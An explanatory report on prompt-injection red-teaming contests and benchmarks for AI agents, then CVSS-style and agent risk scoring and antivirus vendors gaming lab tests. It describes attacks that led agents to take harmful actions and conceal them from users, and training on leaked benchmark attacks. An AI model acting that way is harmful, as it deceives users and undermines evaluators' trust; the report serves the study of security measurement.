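In most Arena scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer on criteria such as concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the language model's check. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 1% to 3% and about 24%.

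A buyer whose agent can send money will care about a fraudulent payment even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Counting every harmful action would raise both models' rates and narrow the gap between them from 17-fold to about eightfold.

The organizers told attackers more than they would usually know, asked vendors to turn off filters and other external safeguards, and ran ten of the 13 models without extended reasoning. The rates therefore describe models without external safeguards in one configuration, which may differ from the products buyers use.

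### Uneven effort

Participants chose which scenarios and models to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. These choices can change the attack success rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails in 10% of attempts in one scenario and never in another. The overall rate is 9% if participants make 900 attempts at the first and 100 at the second, but 1% if they do the reverse.

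Dziemian and colleagues tried to guard against this by hiding the models' names and randomizing which model each participant saw first. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. The researchers conclude that the differences in success rates between models mostly reflect the models themselves, but they warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

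The mix of scenarios also affected average success rates. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a graphical interface and in 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Three of the other models could not process images, so their averages exclude the graphical scenarios.

For every model, successes grew almost linearly with attempts, so attackers succeeded about as often at the end as at the start and showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But these totals include repeated successes in scenarios that someone had already broken. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

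About 60 of 12,000 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. A straight-line rise in successes with attempts could therefore come from attackers repeatedly exploiting a few weaknesses. To judge whether more effort would expose new weaknesses, a buyer would need to know how many additional scenarios had a successful attack with each further thousand attempts.

### Turning the contest into a benchmark

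For the benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. Opus 4.5 again did best, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. The rankings still differed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the contest, did better on the benchmark (45%) than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL (53%).

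The benchmark also contains many more attacks collected from weak models than from strong ones, because more attacks succeeded against the weak models. It includes 344 from Gemini and only 44 from Opus 4.5. None of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus, while the 44 that worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A model that does well on the whole collection may still be vulnerable to these 44 attacks, which are the hardest to resist but make up less than 2% of the benchmark.

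Gray Swan published the contest software but withheld most of the attack texts. The 95 it released had all succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model. It probably withheld the rest to prevent misuse, which is the reason the paper gives for describing the most widely effective templates only in outline. Withholding the attacks also keeps them out of public training data. However, outsiders can't check the full collection for repetition or unrealistic attacks, though Gray Swan offers to test models against it on request.

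Even secret attacks go out of date, so Gray Swan plans to hold new rounds every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

### Giving the attacks to the laboratories

Participating laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK and US institutes receive all the attacks. NIST, which houses the US institute, says this data can improve future security evaluations.

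A laboratory's engineers can use these attacks to see how an agent failed, then retrain the model or add a safeguard. The benefit may extend beyond these particular attacks, because attacks that beat the most robust models usually exploit weaknesses that other models share.

The same data makes it easier to tune a model to the test. Attacks on open-weight models account for 957 of the 2,679 attacks in the first benchmark, and attacks on Claude models for another 337. Anthropic could therefore have almost half of the benchmark's attacks. If it trained on them, the next Claude model would probably score better even if it had learned only to recognize a few templates. Experiments by He and colleagues with repetitive attack collections suggest this is a real danger.

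The institutes also have the other half, so they could check for tuning with the same two-set comparison that would work on AgentDojo. They would compare how much a new Claude model improved on attacks that Anthropic had received with how much it improved on attacks against GPT, Gemini, Grok and Nova models.

New scenarios also help, though old tricks may still work in them. For the next version of the benchmark, IPI, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan and its partners selected 1,130 of the resulting attacks that worked on several models.

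### The figures in system cards

The most widely quoted figures for attack success by number of attempts are for Opus 4.5 on the ART benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, rates went as high as 92%. Anthropic reported two versions of the test in the Opus 4.5 system card. One contained only injections hidden in outside content, and the other added jailbreaks and injections typed directly by the user, which raised attackers' success rates against all the models. Anyone quoting the three figures should therefore state which version they come from.

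Anthropic reported attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, but it measured them on IPI rather than ART. The fall from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 therefore reflects a change of test as well as a change of model. Even for Opus 4.5 alone, the rate varied by test, from 4.7% on ART to 0.5% in the Arena and 2.5% on the benchmark made from the Arena's attacks. Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison because Anthropic tested it on the same version of IPI as Opus 5. The success rate against Opus 5 was less than half that against Opus 4.8 at both one attempt and 15.

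The table compares the reported rates with those given by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
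| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

On IPI, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any bias from this difference should favor the rivals. Anthropic also warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because contestants had attacked that model when they created the benchmark's attacks. Both benchmarks are static tests, so an attacker who adapted to the model could succeed more often.

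A test can change between system cards even if its name stays the same. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, broke Opus 4.5 in 10% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts. The Opus 5 card gives 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%, under the same conditions of extended reasoning and no safeguards. The most likely reason for this threefold increase is a stronger attacker, since Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 when both faced the same one.

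On 1 September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far against indirect prompt injection (IPI). Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but robustness to jailbreaks is a different property from resistance to injection.

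The companies also test different things. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It noted that Meta's AgentDojo figures, which fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, measure its separate guardrails rather than a model in a product.

### Why 100 attempts did not give 99%

The prediction for Opus 4.5 is nearly right at ten attempts and far too high at 100. Unequal scenarios can explain this. If an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the ASR at k attempts is

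the average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Attackers succeed at easy scenarios in the first few attempts. Later gains have to come from the hard scenarios, so the success rate rises more slowly as attempts increase. For a given average success rate at one attempt, the success rate after any larger number of attempts is highest when all scenarios are equally hard.

The published ART figures closely match a simple model in which each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. This model gives success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100.

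But other mixtures fit about as well. If attempts in the harder group succeeded once in 10,000 tries instead of never, the rate at 100 attempts would be 63.4%, too close to the first mixture's 63% to tell them apart. At 10,000 attempts, the first mixture would still give 63%, but the second would give about 86%. The curve therefore can't show whether a third of the scenarios are safe or could be broken with enough attempts.

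The curve would also flatten if many of the 100 attempts used the same technique, because they would tend to fail together. A scenario would then look hard only because nobody had tried a different approach. An evaluator could partly separate these explanations by publishing the success rate for each scenario and technique.

### When the curves cross

Differences in difficulty between scenarios can also reverse a ranking. For example, agent A might fail 2% of attempts in every scenario, while agent B fails every attempt in 5% of scenarios and none in the rest.

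| Attempts per scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

A is better at one or two attempts, and B is better from the third attempt onwards. The vendor of A would want to advertise the rate at one attempt and the vendor of B the rate at 100, and both figures would be accurate.

A would suit a company that expects single, untargeted attacks. B would suit one that expects persistent attackers, especially if the company could find the failing 5% of tasks and keep the agent away from them.

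Published results hint at such reversals. Anthropic reports that when Shade attacked Opus 4.8 through a graphical interface, 7.14% of attempts succeeded with extended reasoning and 6.21% without. By that measure, the model was safer without reasoning. But Shade succeeded at least once in seven of the 14 scenarios with reasoning and in nine without, which gives the opposite ranking.

Anthropic reported a similar result for safeguards on the older Sonnet 4.5. With extended reasoning on, they cut the attack success rate at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. In a test with 14 scenarios, that rise would be a single scenario. Neither case proves that the true curves cross, because such small differences could be due to chance, but both show that a ranking can depend on the number of attempts used for the comparison.

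### FrontierBreach and other rankings

A benchmark from outside the laboratories gives a less flattering picture of Opus 5. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which the security vendor built from its own research into real attacks, inserts attacks into long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Opus 5 scores 10.0% at five attempts. On IPI, five attempts at 0.2% each would give about 1% at most. These are some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error:

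| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | ±6.9 points |

Sampling error could account for some of the ranking. The 2.4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 is well within it, and so is the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. On IPI, Muse Spark, whose name suggests an earlier version, did slightly better than Sol, with attack success rates of 16.5% and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Given the sampling error, the two benchmarks may not disagree about those models.

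Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Opus 5 is larger than the published margins of error can easily explain, but those margins may be too small, in which case the lead could be due to chance. All the leaderboard's percentages match whole numbers out of 210, such as 21 for Opus 5, which would fit either 210 separate cases or 42 cases with five runs each. If there were 42 cases, the score would be a rate per attempt, and the margins could be up to about twice as wide because repeated runs of a case tend to give the same result.

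Opus 5's rate is much higher on PromptArmor's benchmark than on IPI, by more than sampling error can explain. The tasks and attacks both differ. IPI kept attacks that worked across the models in its contest, while PromptArmor adapted attack patterns from its own investigations and advertises high success rates against leading models as a strength of the benchmark. A security vendor benefits from showing that agents are vulnerable, and a laboratory benefits from showing that they are not. Neither motive makes the results wrong, but the absolute rate on any such benchmark depends heavily on which attacks its designers kept.

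Effort settings may also contribute, since PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort while the IPI comparison used extended reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A benchmark that runs all models at one setting may therefore favor some of them.

The sharpest disagreement is over the three versions of GPT-5.6. On IPI, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests of injections in outside content gave the reverse order, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's figures are averages over attempts, so part of the explanation could be that Sol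 fails more often in a few scenarios and Luna less often in many, which could make their curves cross as attempts increase. Differences in scenarios and attacks could also reverse the order, as could chance, because OpenAI's figures are so close together.

Opus 5 was clearly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on both IPI and FrontierBreach, even though the two used different tasks, attacks and effort settings. The size of its advantage is much less certain, since the attack success rate against Sol was ten times that against Opus 5 on IPI but just over three times on FrontierBreach.

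## CVSS: two decades of scoring software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10

Scores in competitions and system cards come from attacking an agent and counting how many attacks succeed. Software companies have long used a different kind of security score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst works out the score from a description of the flaw, without attacking anything. The first version of CVSS appeared in 2005, and many organizations now use it to decide which flaws to fix first, although its maintainers warn against relying on it alone. Two recent projects have tried to build similar scores for AI agents.

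### What the number rates

A CVSS score describes one flaw and doesn't rate the product that contains it or estimate how likely an attack is. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the nonprofit that owns the system, divides the metrics in version 3.1 into three groups. Base metrics cover qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether working attack code exists, and environmental metrics cover a particular user's systems. The last two groups are optional, and people commonly use the base score alone.

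The vendor or whoever reports the flaw normally calculates the base score, according to Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A*. Public databases may then add their own. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) did much of this scoring until it fell behind, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now fills in missing scores too.

The analyst produces a version 3.1 base score by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take some action. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

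Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, with no account, no special conditions and no action by a user. The impact on all three properties is high, but the damage stays within the vulnerable component. The formula then gives

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The 0.56 is the weight for high impact. The last four numbers in the second line are the weights for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user action. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

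If the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, the analyst rates its complexity as high. This lowers the complexity weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score to 8.1, so the flaw is no longer rated critical. A one-step change in any of the other three exploitability metrics, such as requiring an ordinary user account, would lower the score to 8.8, which is also below the critical band.

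### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST published version 4.0 in 2023, though version 3.1 remains common in vulnerability databases, according to Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1*. The new version replaces the formula with a method that groups similar combinations of metrics and looks up a score for each group. The worked example scores 9.3 instead of 9.8.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the other main changes. A new metric records whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target system. Analysts now distinguish attacks that require a user to actively do something from those that only require a user to be present as usual. They also rate damage to other systems separately instead of using the confusing scope metric.

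The new version also labels each score with the groups of metrics behind it. CVSS-B uses only base metrics, while CVSS-BTE adds threat metrics (previously called temporal metrics) and environmental metrics. The security company Rapid7 (2023) explained before the release that nobody should use CVSS-B alone to assess risk, but that CVSS-BTE comes much closer to measuring it. When an analyst leaves out the extra metrics, the calculation assumes the highest severity for each, according to FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, so a base score is close to a worst case.

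The optional metrics can change scores substantially. In *Desperately Seeking Severity*, Manion (2017) compared scores from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University where he worked. Under version 2, 47% of the center's base scores were high. The share fell to 27% after its analysts added temporal metrics, and to 8% after they added environmental metrics. Version 3 dropped one of those environmental metrics, the proportion of systems affected.

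A new version of CVSS can also change an old flaw's severity score. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read private data from a server's memory, had a base score of 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.

### Objections to the formula

In December 2018, Manion and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that too many organizations treat the base score as a measure of risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Risk depends on who is attacking and what a victim would lose, and the base score includes neither.

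They also argued that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. Labels such as "low" and "high" give an order but not the distances between levels. The formula assigns a number to each label, then multiplies and adds the numbers as if those distances were known. Manion had earlier described how experts ranked flaws by severity and the designers then created mathematics to fit the rankings.

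The draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared CVSS version 3 scores with the closest set of scores that fully agreed with the recorded opinions of the system's maintainers. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The final version (NIST, 2022) argues that if the equation reflects expert opinion, people can use it without understanding its odd construction. This answers the complaint that the equation's constants are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about which flaws do the most harm.

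### The same flaw, rated twice

Even a perfect formula would produce inconsistent scores if its inputs were inconsistent. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaw. The participants disagreed about the attacker's position, user interaction and scope, even for some of the most widespread types. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity.

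The 68% is less alarming than it sounds, because each person rated four flaws and the figure presumably includes anyone who changed at least one rating. If the changes were independent, about a quarter of individual ratings would have changed. The 59 participants were also volunteers from the first survey. Still, a quarter is a lot when people are applying the same rules to the same descriptions.

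Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with unclear metrics than with evaluators' work experience or their knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of them had never read. If two analysts scoring a flaw like the one in the worked example disagreed only about whether the attack requires a user to do something, they would score it 9.8 and 8.8, and only one of them would call it critical.

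### Why curl stopped using it

Some software developers have given up on CVSS. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet and has more than 20 billion installations. Stenberg (2025), *CVSS is dead to us*, explains that his team rates curl's flaws only as low, medium, high or critical. A developer can't know how all those installations use the code, and the base metrics can't show that a flaw affects only a few unusual installations.

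Because curl publishes no CVSS scores, CISA adds them. In late 2024 it rated a curl flaw 9.1, or critical, although curl's developers had rated it low. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or less, since 5.3 was a score he had got from the calculator. Within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4, at first without explanation. By then security websites had already reported a critical flaw in curl.

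Readers replied that his complaint was about CISA's analysts, not CVSS, and that users are supposed to adjust the score for their own systems. The first point is fair, since a better-informed analyst would probably not have chosen 9.1. The second assumes organizations make the adjustment, but many rely on scanners that alert whenever a published score passes a threshold.

### Reasons to shade a score

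Those thresholds give people a reason to care about the number for its own sake. Stenberg has heard of contracts that require a company to deal with such alerts within a set number of days or face consequences. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat said in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that auditors and regulators pick a level and tell companies to fix everything above it. He blamed "the blind faith that someone's CVSS score is immutable for everything".

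Under such a rule, a vendor that scores its own flaws would benefit from lower scores, because its customers would have less urgent work. People who find flaws benefit from higher scores where rewards depend on severity, as they do at curl. Database analysts may also prefer to score too high. Allor said that the NVD had 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, and that they assumed the worst case when they knew little about a flaw.

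These accounts are good evidence that vendors have a motive to lower scores, but none documents a vendor doing so deliberately. The closest example comes from curl, whose team discussed publishing made-up scores to keep CISA from adding wrong ones, but decided against it because that would be close to lying. Deliberately lowered scores would be hard to detect. Honest analysts already disagree about whether a flaw requires user interaction, so a vendor that always chose the answer that lowered the score could appear to be scoring honestly.

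### The case for keeping it

Sasha Romanosky, who helped create CVSS and now works at the Rand Corporation, told CyberScoop that he knew it was imperfect but had seen nothing better in 25 or 30 years. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, about 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

One reason is that each score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations that shows the value chosen for every metric. Version 3.1 has 2,592 possible combinations but at most 101 scores, so an 8.8 could describe a flaw that needs a user's click or one that needs an account. The vector distinguishes the two and lets critics dispute a particular choice, as Stenberg could with CISA's 9.1. Critics can't do the same with an AI agent's attack success rate unless the evaluator also publishes the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge.

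Assigning a shared score is also fast enough for a first sort of thousands of flaws. Participants in the study took about five minutes per assessment on average. Much of the trouble with CVSS comes from misuse, as its defenders say, especially from treating a worst-case base score as a measure of risk. But raters also disagree when they use the system as intended, and educating buyers wouldn't fix that.

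### Different questions, different tools

Several newer tools help with questions that the base score cannot answer.

| Tool | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How severe is this flaw? | 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | How likely are attackers to exploit it soon? | A probability |
| CISA's list | Has anyone already exploited it? | Listed or not |
| SSVC | What should this organization do about it? | An action |

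The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, uses data to estimate the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited. Romanosky helped develop it because the flaws with the highest CVSS scores were not always the ones attackers used. Allor praised the idea but warned that EPSS has good data on Microsoft and Adobe products but little on routers or open-source software. A low probability may therefore mean only that exploitation wasn't being monitored.

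CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities does not rely on forecasts. It is the most direct evidence of danger, but a flaw can appear on it only after an attacker has used it against a victim and someone has detected the attack.

More than 40,000 new flaws appeared in 2024, according to Stenberg, and this volume makes it more valuable to know which ones attackers exploit. Suppose attackers exploit 1.4% of all flaws, and 40% of all flaws score high or critical. Then attackers exploit at most 3.5% of the high and critical flaws, which a company that prioritizes by score would fix first.

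*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder, Manion and colleagues, 2021) presents Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees for different kinds of organization instead of a score. An analyst answers questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and arrives at an action, such as waiting for the next scheduled update or fixing the flaw immediately.

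SSVC avoids doing arithmetic with labels, but it still depends on people's answers. According to CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees*, people who disagreed about a result in informal tests during SSVC's development had often understood the situation differently. The developers then gave everyone the same information to test only the wording of the questions, but in practice analysts have to find that information themselves.

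### AIVSS: adding agency to CVSS

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, is adapting CVSS to AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act without approval and use powerful tools.

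According to OWASP, an assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, C. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and use of natural language, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. If F is the sum of those ratings, then

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T] × M

T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

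The agent's features add part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so the scores of minor flaws rise the most. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. The agent's features add up to 6.5, which gives a factor of 0.65, and the existence of a demonstration gives a factor of 0.97. The increase is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score of 7.1 is high, even though the assistant has no external tools.

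OWASP works through ten examples, whose CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover every band from low to critical. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells readers to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a company with these ten flaws could not use the scores to rank the seven critical ones. The examples are only illustrations, which OWASP chose to represent its main categories of risk. But any powerful agent will have a high sum of features, which will push most of its flaws towards the top of the scale.

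The safeguards setting has the opposite effect. OWASP's first example, an agent that an attacker turns against a company's internal systems, scores 9.9 with weak safeguards. If the assessor rates the safeguards as strong, the score falls to 6.6, which is medium. OWASP requires evidence that strong safeguards are effective, validated and consistently enforceable. If nobody has validated them against realistic misuse or adversarial conditions, the assessor can rate them no higher than partial.

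An adaptive attack could therefore affect the score only through the assessor's opinion of what counts as validation. The formula has no term for the number of attempts, the attacker's skill or the share of attacks that succeed. A vendor could test its filter against AgentDojo's old attacks, find that none succeed, and describe the filter as validated. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work.

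### AIRQ: rating 100 agents from documents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) rates whole agents instead of single flaws. Adversa AI, the security vendor that led the project, calls it the first independent security rating of AI agents (*AIRQ*, 2026). Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov applied it to 100 agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026).

The method, set out in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, combines three ratings. Attack surface (A, from 1 to 10) is how easily someone could compromise the agent. Blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) is how much damage a compromised agent could do. Defense controls (D, from 0 to 15) sums five ratings of safeguards such as input filters and sandboxes. The overall score is

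B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is better, but the score rises in proportion to the damage the agent could do. An agent with an attack surface of 6, weak defenses of 3 and a blast radius of 4 scores 2.75, which Adversa AI's guide labels critical risk. If its owner gives it enough extra access to raise the blast radius to 8 and changes nothing else, the score doubles to 5.51, which the guide labels low risk. If the new access also raised the attack surface to 8, the score would be 5.19, still low risk.

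Adversa AI intends the number to express how much capability an organization can adopt when its defenses match its exposure, so the company designed it to reward powerful agents. That may be reasonable to measure, but the label "low risk" could lead buyers to read the number as a measure of robustness. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well overall while falling in the quadrant for agents with large attack surfaces and weak defenses.

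News of a successful attack raises the attack surface rating, which can also have the perverse effect of improving the overall score. Each of the rating's ten parts rises by up to 2 points if someone has published evidence against the particular agent. An agent with an attack surface of 5, a blast radius of 6 and defenses of 9 scores 6.86. Suppose a researcher then publishes a severe attack on the way it runs tools, a part that carries 15% of the weight. The attack surface rises to 5.6, and the overall score improves to 6.91, because more exposure raises the score when the defense rating is above 7. The score would fall only if the raters also lowered the defense rating.

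A published flaw adds a penalty of 2 points if its CVSS score is 7.0 or higher, and normally 1.5 points if it is lower. A dispute over a CVSS score, like the one over curl's 9.1, could therefore change an agent's rating.

Some of AIRQ's rules make it harder to game. Raters score the agent's default settings, so a vendor gets no credit for a sandbox that users must switch on. They also cap the rating for any safeguard that outsiders can't verify. Neelou and colleagues found no public evidence behind 83% of the defense points they awarded, which is useful for buyers to know.

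But the ratings come from documents. AI systems gather public information about each agent, write a profile and calculate the scores, and people review the results that the systems flag. The published method doesn't describe testing the agents with attacks. An agent that no researcher has examined will therefore have fewer penalties than one that many researchers have examined, and Neelou and colleagues advise reading a clean record "as unexamined, not safe".

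Press coverage can easily drop that caution. Only 11% of the agents fell in AIRQ's Fortified Leaders quadrant, which is for agents with a large attack surface and strong defenses. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claimed in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document", although AIRQ's method doesn't involve sending agents any documents.

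## Antivirus tests and products prepared for the examiner

AIRQ's raters work from documents, but antivirus laboratories run each product against real malware. Buyers see the results as scores and awards on boxes and websites. In 2015 three leading laboratories accused two companies of gaming the tests. One company had submitted a product with different settings from the ones most of its customers used, and the other had set its product to skip the programs used in a speed test.

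### How laboratories score a product

A laboratory collects malware samples and counts how many an antivirus product detects or blocks. It also counts false alarms, harmless files that the product wrongly flags. Many laboratories also measure how much the product slows down a computer. AV-TEST in Germany awards up to six points each for protection, performance and usability, which mainly reflects false alarms. AV-Comparatives in Austria ranks products. Virus Bulletin in the UK runs VB100, a pass-or-fail certification.

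False alarms are rare, so measuring them takes many files. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* gives the limit for false alarms as 0.05% of clean files, or one in 2,000. A product at that limit would have a 95% chance of getting through 100 clean files without a mistake, but would raise about 50 false alarms in 100,000. Virus Bulletin can check so many files because it tests only static detection, in which the product examines files without anyone running them. The test therefore leaves out defenses that act only once a program starts behaving suspiciously.

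### What Qihoo 360 submitted

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company, had more than 509 million monthly users of its PC security products. Its antivirus program contained four detection engines, including one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender and Qihoo's own, called QVM. On 30 April 2015 the three laboratories reported in *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* that every product Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as they could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Customers could change the settings, but most people never do.

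Qihoo confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. It also acknowledged adjusting other settings for the tests, such as sending the product's online lookups to servers near the laboratories.

The laboratories had obtained the software from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China, according to Computerworld. If they had downloaded it themselves, they might still have received the test configuration, since some seemingly public pages on Qihoo's websites also offered it. He Yini reported in *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (2015) that the investigation began after an anonymous observer published an article on a platform owned by Baidu, a rival of Qihoo.

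All three laboratories revoked Qihoo's certifications and rankings for the year. AV-Comparatives also suspended the company from its main public tests for the rest of 2015, according to a staff member's post in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Test April 2015*.

Qihoo denied any manipulation, saying that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it had left the Bitdefender engine off in the public version because most users had computers with little processing power. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reported that Qihoo also claimed on Facebook that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories, which flagged add-ons that were legitimate in China. That might justify different rules for add-ons, but it does not explain why a rating should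 be based on an engine that most customers weren't using. Even if Qihoo did declare its settings, readers of the published results had no way to know about them.

How much protection customers lost is less clear. The laboratories called the loss considerable, but AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists a version labeled QVM that scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection in December 2014, the same as another Qihoo product in that round. There was a clear gap by October 2017, when a later Qihoo product scored 1 with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines switched on. AV-TEST listed these as separate products with the engines in their names, so readers could see which configuration earned each score.

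Qihoo announced it would leave all three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. AV-TEST still listed a new Qihoo result that August and named both engines.

### Tencent's list of exempt programs

During the investigation, Qihoo accused Baidu and another Chinese company, Tencent, of also submitting special versions. The laboratories found settings marked with the names of test laboratories in all three companies' products. They found no evidence that these settings gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted both companies' explanations. Within a week, however, the laboratories found a different problem with Tencent.

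AV-TEST noticed that Tencent's product had become much faster from one month to the next. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, explained that the product recognized the programs in the speed benchmark by their file names and did not scan them. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product's performance fell significantly. The list of exempt programs had also grown each month to match the next benchmark. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said the software sent so much data back to Tencent that it was hard to keep any test secret.

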